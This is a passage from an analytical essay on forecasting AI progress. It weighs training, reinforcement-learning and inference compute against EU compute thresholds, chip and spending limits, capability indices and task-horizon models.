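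Ord's other concern is inference during training. A developer can let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeat. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way. It searched thousands of possible continuations before each move, then trained its network to choose the resulting moves without the search. After many rounds, the network reached a rating of 3,055, a professional level, without search and 5,185 with it. Developers don't appear to have made the full loop work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla considers this concern harder to dismiss because developers are making models smaller and cheaper to run, which also makes generating training data with them cheaper.

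The EU's rules would count much of this inference, but the total could depend on whether the developer keeps training the same network. Suppose it runs ten rounds, each using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate data and train on it. If it trains the same network throughout, the total is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the threshold. If it trains a fresh network each time, each earlier network is only a parent model used in distillation, and under a literal reading only the last round's 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP counts. Starting from scratch would normally take more compute per round, which limits the loophole. The Commission could also invoke its general rule that all compute contributing to a model's capabilities counts.

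Ord adds that the EU's threshold requires oversight only when a company places a model on the EU market, so a company could improve a model internally for some time without anyone outside knowing. The guidelines narrow this gap by requiring a company that plans a European release to notify the Commission before training ends, but the gap remains for models the company never intends to sell there. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis in which Pistillo reads the Act more broadly, as covering internal use with only narrow exceptions.

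### Proposals for changing the rules

Ansari says the EU Act, the revoked US executive order and the emerging British rules don't address inference. It's true that their thresholds don't count inference after release. But about a fifth of Heron's EU total is inference, from Egret's writing and Heron's own rollouts. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to take inference compute into account when they assess risk. The gap is therefore mainly in which models the rules cover, rather than in how developers have to test covered models.

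One fix Ord considers is a second, lower threshold. The rules would cover any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, and any model above about 10²⁴ FLOP whose post-training prepares it to use a lot of inference. This would have covered R1. Ord reasonably worries that it would blur a clear line. Reasoning training is now standard for leading models, so the lower threshold would in practice become the main one and cover many more developers.

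*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, focuses on training. According to Ansari, it proposes a framework for defining, measuring and updating cumulative thresholds, and leaves enforcement at the inference stage as an open problem. The Commission can change the threshold or add other indicators without a new Act. Such updates could keep the threshold near the leading models as training compute grows, but even a better training threshold can't be used to predict how much inference a user will buy.

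Others would regulate inference directly. In a poster, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for each call to the model, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep full reasoning traces for high-risk uses. Testing at the declared maximum makes sense given the evidence that scores depend on the budget. But Caparelli Piochi also notes that one agent can make hundreds of calls on a single task. The total can therefore far exceed the limit per call, so the declaration should cover the whole task.

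Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first filter and add controls on inference, when companies run models for users. He rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. The rating measures only whether the technology exists, not whether it would satisfy a regulator. For example, cloud companies could check who their customers are, as others have proposed for large training runs. But inference involves vast numbers of small requests, rather than the few large customers and long jobs of training, and monitoring those requests intrudes far more on privacy.

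Controls of this kind depend on a company that controls the user's access to the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own chips can choose how much inference compute to use. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers of such models instead publish the relevant information with the model, but stating the intended amount of inference compute doesn't enforce it. For open-weight models, regulators have to decide whom to regulate before release, so they still rely on training compute or on capability tests that allow a generous amount of inference compute.

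Capability tests could also replace compute as the trigger. Ord thinks the EU could do this under the existing Act, through the Commission's power to designate models, while California would have to change its law. But someone would have to test a model to find out whether the rules apply to it, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts. Ord also cites a proposal to regulate companies instead of individual models. R&D compute would suit that approach better than any count for a single model, because it includes the experiments and internal models that a count of final runs leaves out.

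## Extrapolating a compute trend after the shift

Whichever total forecasters choose, they usually plot it over time and extend the line. That worked while pretraining was nearly all of training compute, because the total grew at about the same rate as pretraining. Training compute now has two parts that have grown at very different rates, and the faster-growing part could keep up its pace only while it was small.

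### A worked example

Suppose a developer pretrains every model with the same 1 unit of compute. Reinforcement learning (RL) compute starts at 1% of that and grows tenfold every four months, as it did between o1 and o3. The training budget starts at about 1 unit and grows fourfold a year, roughly the rate Epoch AI gave in May 2025 for the largest training runs.

| Month | Pretraining | RL if its trend continued | RL within the budget | Total | Budget |
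|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 | about 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 1 | 100 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,000 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 24 | 1 | 10,000 | 15 | 16 | 16 |

RL compute follows its trend until just after month 9, when training uses up the whole budget. After that, RL can use only the compute left over from pretraining. RL compute grows fivefold between months 12 and 24, down from a thousandfold a year before the limit, and its growth rate then approaches the budget's fourfold a year.

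A forecaster who tracks only pretraining sees a flat line and predicts no change, while total compute rises sixteenfold in two years. A forecaster who tracks only RL has, by month 8, three points that form a straight line on a log scale. Extending that line gives 10 units in month 12, more than three times the real figure, and 10,000 in month 24, which is 625 times the entire budget.

The total is also misleading at first. By month 4 it has grown 9%, or about 29% a year, and at that rate it would reach only 1.3 in month 12. By month 8 it has grown another 82%, a sixfold annual rate that is too fast to last. These totals don't show where the budget will stop the growth. The forecaster has to extend each part separately, add the results, and cap the sum at a budget estimated from other data, such as chips and spending.

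The month in which RL fills the budget depends heavily on RL's starting size. It is between months 14 and 15, instead of month 9, if RL starts at 0.1% of pretraining, and about month 3 if RL starts at 10%. The budget's growth rate matters much less. Epoch AI later estimated that the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and using that figure delays the date by only about three weeks.

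Even a correct compute forecast doesn't determine how fast capability will improve. By Ord's ratios, a tenfold increase in RL compute improves capability a third as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If we count each tenfold increase in RL as one step of progress, the developer gains three steps a year at first. With pretraining fixed, it gains only 0.7 of a step between months 12 and 24. If it instead increased both pretraining and RL fourfold a year, it would gain 2.4 steps. The same slowdown in RL could therefore reduce the pace of progress by three-quarters if pretraining stays fixed, or by only a fifth if the developer returns to scaling it.

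### Three forecasts from 2025

Epoch AI made a similar calculation in May 2025. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months from near DeepSeek-R1's level, it would probably catch up with the largest training runs by 2026. Growth in RL compute would then slow to about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too.

The assumed starting point was too high, because DeepSeek's later disclosures imply roughly 60 times less RL compute than Epoch had estimated. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it closes the gap with the largest training runs by about 2.4 orders of magnitude a year, so starting 60 times lower delays the date it catches up by about nine months. However, OpenAI's o3 may have used much more RL compute than R1, which would bring that date forward again.

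RL seems to have caught up with pretraining at xAI by July 2025, two months after the forecast, and post-training had overtaken pretraining at Cursor by February 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't disclosed what share of their training compute goes to RL, so we can't check the forecast for the developers it mattered most for. No developer has published enough RL compute totals to show whether growth slowed afterwards.

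In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training compute was growing so fast that tripling it would soon nearly triple total training compute, and Epoch doubted this growth could last much more than a year. The prediction appears to have come true with GPT-6 Astra.

That prediction was fairly safe, because OpenAI's computing capacity was growing so fast that a training run could become much larger without taking a larger share of its chips. The reasoning behind the forecast is harder to check, because OpenAI hasn't said how much of Astra's compute went to RL. Epoch had also warned that shortages of pretraining data or RL tasks could limit training, and that a return to the old growth rate might not last long.

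In November 2025, Ord forecast that cheap RL scaling would end after one or two tenfold increases beyond GPT-5. At the earlier pace, two increases after GPT-5's release would have taken until April 2026. If he is right, RL compute has since grown little faster than developers' budgets. Astra's size is not enough to tell whether he is right without a breakdown of its compute.

### What happened to capability

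Capability is easier to follow than compute because outsiders can test the models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The record was 147.1 when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 Pro raised it to 161.7. That gain of 14.6 points is close to the average of 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for record-setting reasoning models since September 2024.

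The slowdown that Epoch thought possible in May 2025 has not appeared on this index. The record also kept rising after Ord's forecast, by about 16 points a year between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. We can't tell from either result whether growth in RL compute slowed. New base models, better algorithms or longer answers could have compensated for a slowdown, and the index doesn't separate their effects.

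Ord also suggested that "we may be losing the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence", meaning that future gains would come mostly from giving models longer to work. A rising index doesn't refute this, because longer work raises benchmark scores too. Testing it would require scores for successive models at a fixed inference budget.

Astra is a small test of extrapolating capability directly. Using data from 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing the model, Epoch AI's trend line gives 165.3 for the release date, with a 90% prediction interval from 162 to 171. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a score of 166. (Scores vary slightly between editions, and GPT-5.6 Sol has 161 in the first source and 162 in the second.) Extending the line for non-reasoning models, which rose about 6 points a year, would have given only 145.

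Compute would have predicted some of these scores poorly. Grok 4 had a very large training run but scored 146.9, about the same as o3 had three months earlier. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points more than DeepSeek-V3, although both had the same pretraining. Non-reasoning models took about a year to gain that much.

### A break dated before o1

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, used data up to December 2025 and dated the acceleration to April 2024. From then on, the record rose about 90% faster, at about 15 points a year. OpenAI didn't release o1 until September 2024, which seems to rule out reasoning models as the cause.

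The date is weaker evidence than it looks because fitting a continuous line to a jump can date the change too early. In Epoch AI's later analysis, the trend for reasoning models starts at 137.3 on the day of o1's release, when the trend for non-reasoning models stands at 132.6. Progress jumped by nearly 5 points and then continued at more than twice the old rate. A continuous line with one bend can't jump, so it has to bend early to reach the later scores. If we extend the steeper trend backwards, it meets the non-reasoning trend in early February 2024. If the earlier analysis fitted a line of this kind, it could have dated the break to April even if nothing changed until September.

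Yet models without reasoning training also seem to have improved faster from early 2024. The best non-reasoning score barely moved for almost a year, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It then rose by 11 points over the next twelve months, to 137.6 with GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year combines these two periods.

These early scores are uncertain. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130, so the first year may not have been as flat as it looks. Some later non-reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-V3, learned from reasoning models. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus by 3.5 points in June 2024, before o1 was available, which suggests that learning from reasoning models was not the only source of improvement.

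Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predict progress better than other curves. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, compared each curve's predictions with the results from the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. Any extrapolation would benefit from this check, because a curve that fits past data well may still predict badly.

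Separate lines did best overall on three of four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon at 50% reliability and an index of mathematics tests. On those measures, reasoning models showed a one-off jump followed by growth two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the growth rate is less certain than the speed-up itself. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, which is built from a programming test called WeirdML. That test allows five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch has only about a year of results on it from before reasoning models.

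The comparison can't isolate RL, because within the same few months developers also began using more inference compute and training models to write reasoning tokens. Epoch also counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model in its later trend, so it attributes any later improvement in pretraining to reasoning models. Reasoning models are still the best single explanation for the faster growth in mathematics and programming. There is much weaker evidence that they explain all of it, or that progress will speed up as much where a program can't easily check the answers.

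### How much room is left to grow

In the worked example, the budget grew fourfold a year without limit. OpenAI's computing capacity did grow that fast in 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity only tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could outgrow the rest of the industry because together they used only about 15 to 20% of operating capacity at the end of that year.

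Suppose the two companies start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple theirs every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Soon after that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes and installs chips.

Judging by more recent sales figures, the room could run out sooner. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023. It had earlier put growth in total capacity at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The 2.5 figure covers only new chips, while the 3.3 figure covers all chips in place, but if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too. With 2.5 instead of 3 in the example, the two companies would reach 80% in about three years.

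Sales may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Customers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips, whose first sales were not yet in the data.

Faster production would require much more money. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, buying 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before requires spending to grow about 68% annually, which is close to the 70% annual growth in the largest cloud companies' capital spending. Buying four times as much each year would require spending to grow 2.7-fold annually.

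Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. In June, it projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies could keep increasing spending for a while by borrowing. Even if spending stayed flat, they would buy more computing power each year because chips keep improving, so a financial limit would slow the compute trend without stopping it.

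### How a slowdown affects training and inference

A developer whose total compute is growing more slowly can still enlarge its largest training run for a while. Final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so the company could enlarge them by taking chips from experiments. It could also train for longer. The size of the largest known run might therefore show a compute shortage only after a delay.

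Inference is harder to postpone, because a company needs capacity whenever its customers ask for answers. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI. Suppose it has 50 units for each, and inference use quadruples the next year to 200. If total capacity also quadruples, to 400, R&D can quadruple too. If the total grows only 2.5-fold, to 250, R&D stays at 50 unless the company raises prices or limits inference use.

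The two uses also depend on different features of a chip. Pretraining mostly needs fast arithmetic, while writing answers and generating rollouts are usually limited by how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. When a system serves many users at once, it can use each fetch of the model's parameters for all of them, but Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that it must also fetch a separate stored record of each user's text.

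Serving long texts therefore takes a lot of chip capacity. Epoch's researchers estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could generate at the end of 2025 with an open model, Kimi K2.6. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the total was about 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is more typical of a coding agent on a long task, it fell to 500 million. Agents can use up capacity that would be ample for ordinary chat.

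The same researchers estimated that inference capacity for a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is rough because it relies on token counts from companies such as Google and doesn't show how large their models are. If both rates continued, prices for the best models would rise and many users would switch to smaller ones. Those smaller models would also be improving, so an ordinary user might still see progress during a shortage.

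Newer evidence suggests that inference capacity is less constrained than it seemed. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity for agents' inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. If agents' use still grew tenfold a year, demand would outpace capacity by a factor of about 2.2 annually, down from 2.9 under the earlier estimate.

This matters for reinforcement learning too, because generating rollouts is inference. Chips that generate tokens more efficiently could let a developer run more RL in the same time, even if its capacity in FLOP per second grew slowly. Pretraining has less to gain. A forecast that projects chip capacity but assumes fixed utilisation would miss the improvement.

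### From slower compute to shorter task horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower growth in R&D compute would do to METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, E is compute for experiments, and A measures how much better algorithms have become. In the first equation, either more training compute or better algorithms can lengthen the horizon. In the second, experiments improve algorithms, λ sets how strongly progress depends on experiments, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

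If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, and that the horizon and R&D compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these assumptions, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of R&D compute. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

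The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, models would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2029, but the slowdown would delay this to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The slowdown delays the higher standard more because models are further from meeting it when growth slows. In the example above, each remaining doubling takes seven extra months, so a milestone six doublings away is delayed by three and a half years, and one twelve doublings away is delayed by seven years.

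Whitfill and colleagues checked the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models with similar algorithms but different amounts of training compute. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A common slope for horizon against compute, both on logarithmic scales, explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after an adjustment for how each developer had divided compute between model size and data. The largest models fell slightly below the line, which may mean that returns diminish. This check doesn't cover whether slower growth in experiments reduces algorithmic progress, which the forecast also depends on.

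The model depends on a steady past trend, which has also come into question. Epoch AI's 2026 study found that METR's horizon grew faster with reasoning models, while OpenAI's compute kept growing about fourfold a year. If the horizon now doubles every four months, halving compute growth would lengthen that to eight months under the same proportional rule, and the milestones would arrive much earlier than Whitfill's team forecast.

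Their R&D total also leaves out inference compute, although AISI's tests showed that a larger token budget can make a model's horizon several times longer. More inference could offset some of a training slowdown, unless the shortage also made inference too expensive.

The forecast also assumes that experiments limit algorithmic progress more than research staff do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the opposite assumption and gets a very different result. He models AI systems as replacements for human researchers and asks whether progress could keep accelerating with no growth in chips or staff. For that to happen, the systems must become able to do new research tasks and must also need less compute for tasks they can already do. Both improvements must be fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

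Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. Most of the uncertainty comes from how quickly the compute needed for each task is falling. Acceleration occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. But his model excludes shortages of training and experimental compute, which are the constraints Whitfill's team studies, so the two papers don't measure the same effect. Together they show that a forecast for slower compute growth depends on whether running more AI researchers can replace running more experiments.

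### What forecasters track instead

Some forecasters now start from measures closer to what AI systems do. The AI Futures Project uses task horizons, coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programming) and revenue to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. Tadepalli uses METR's task horizon, which he reports has doubled every four to seven months, to estimate how quickly AI can take over research tasks. These measures include the effects of pretraining, RL and inference, so forecasters don't have to convert between them.

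Alternative measures have problems too. A task horizon depends on the token budget and covers mainly software work. Coding uplift is hard to measure, and usage is a poor substitute for it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. This shows rapid adoption, but some of the extra use may replace work that was already quick or produce code that nobody needs.

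Revenue shows what customers will pay for. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But revenue can also fall because of a price cut even as capability rises, or grow because a product succeeds with no change to the underlying model.

These series can also have the same problem as RL compute in the worked example. Doubling every month means growing about 4,000-fold a year, and tripling every quarter means about 80-fold. Neither can continue for long, and the series don't show when they will slow. Compute can help set the limit, because every answer a company sells and every task an agent performs uses chips. If usage grows tenfold and inference capacity grows fivefold, the difference has to come from more efficient models, idle capacity or a larger share of the world's chips.

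Compute also helps more with distant forecasts than with near ones. Epoch AI's capability trend line puts the record at about 170 points at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. Most of the chips behind those models are already running, so a compute estimate adds little to the trend. By 2030, a developer whose capacity had grown fourfold a year since 2026 would have about 6.5 times as much as one whose capacity had grown 2.5-fold a year. A forecaster can therefore start from the capability trend and add separate cases for the years after about 2028, using planned data centers, chip production and spending to judge how likely each case is.
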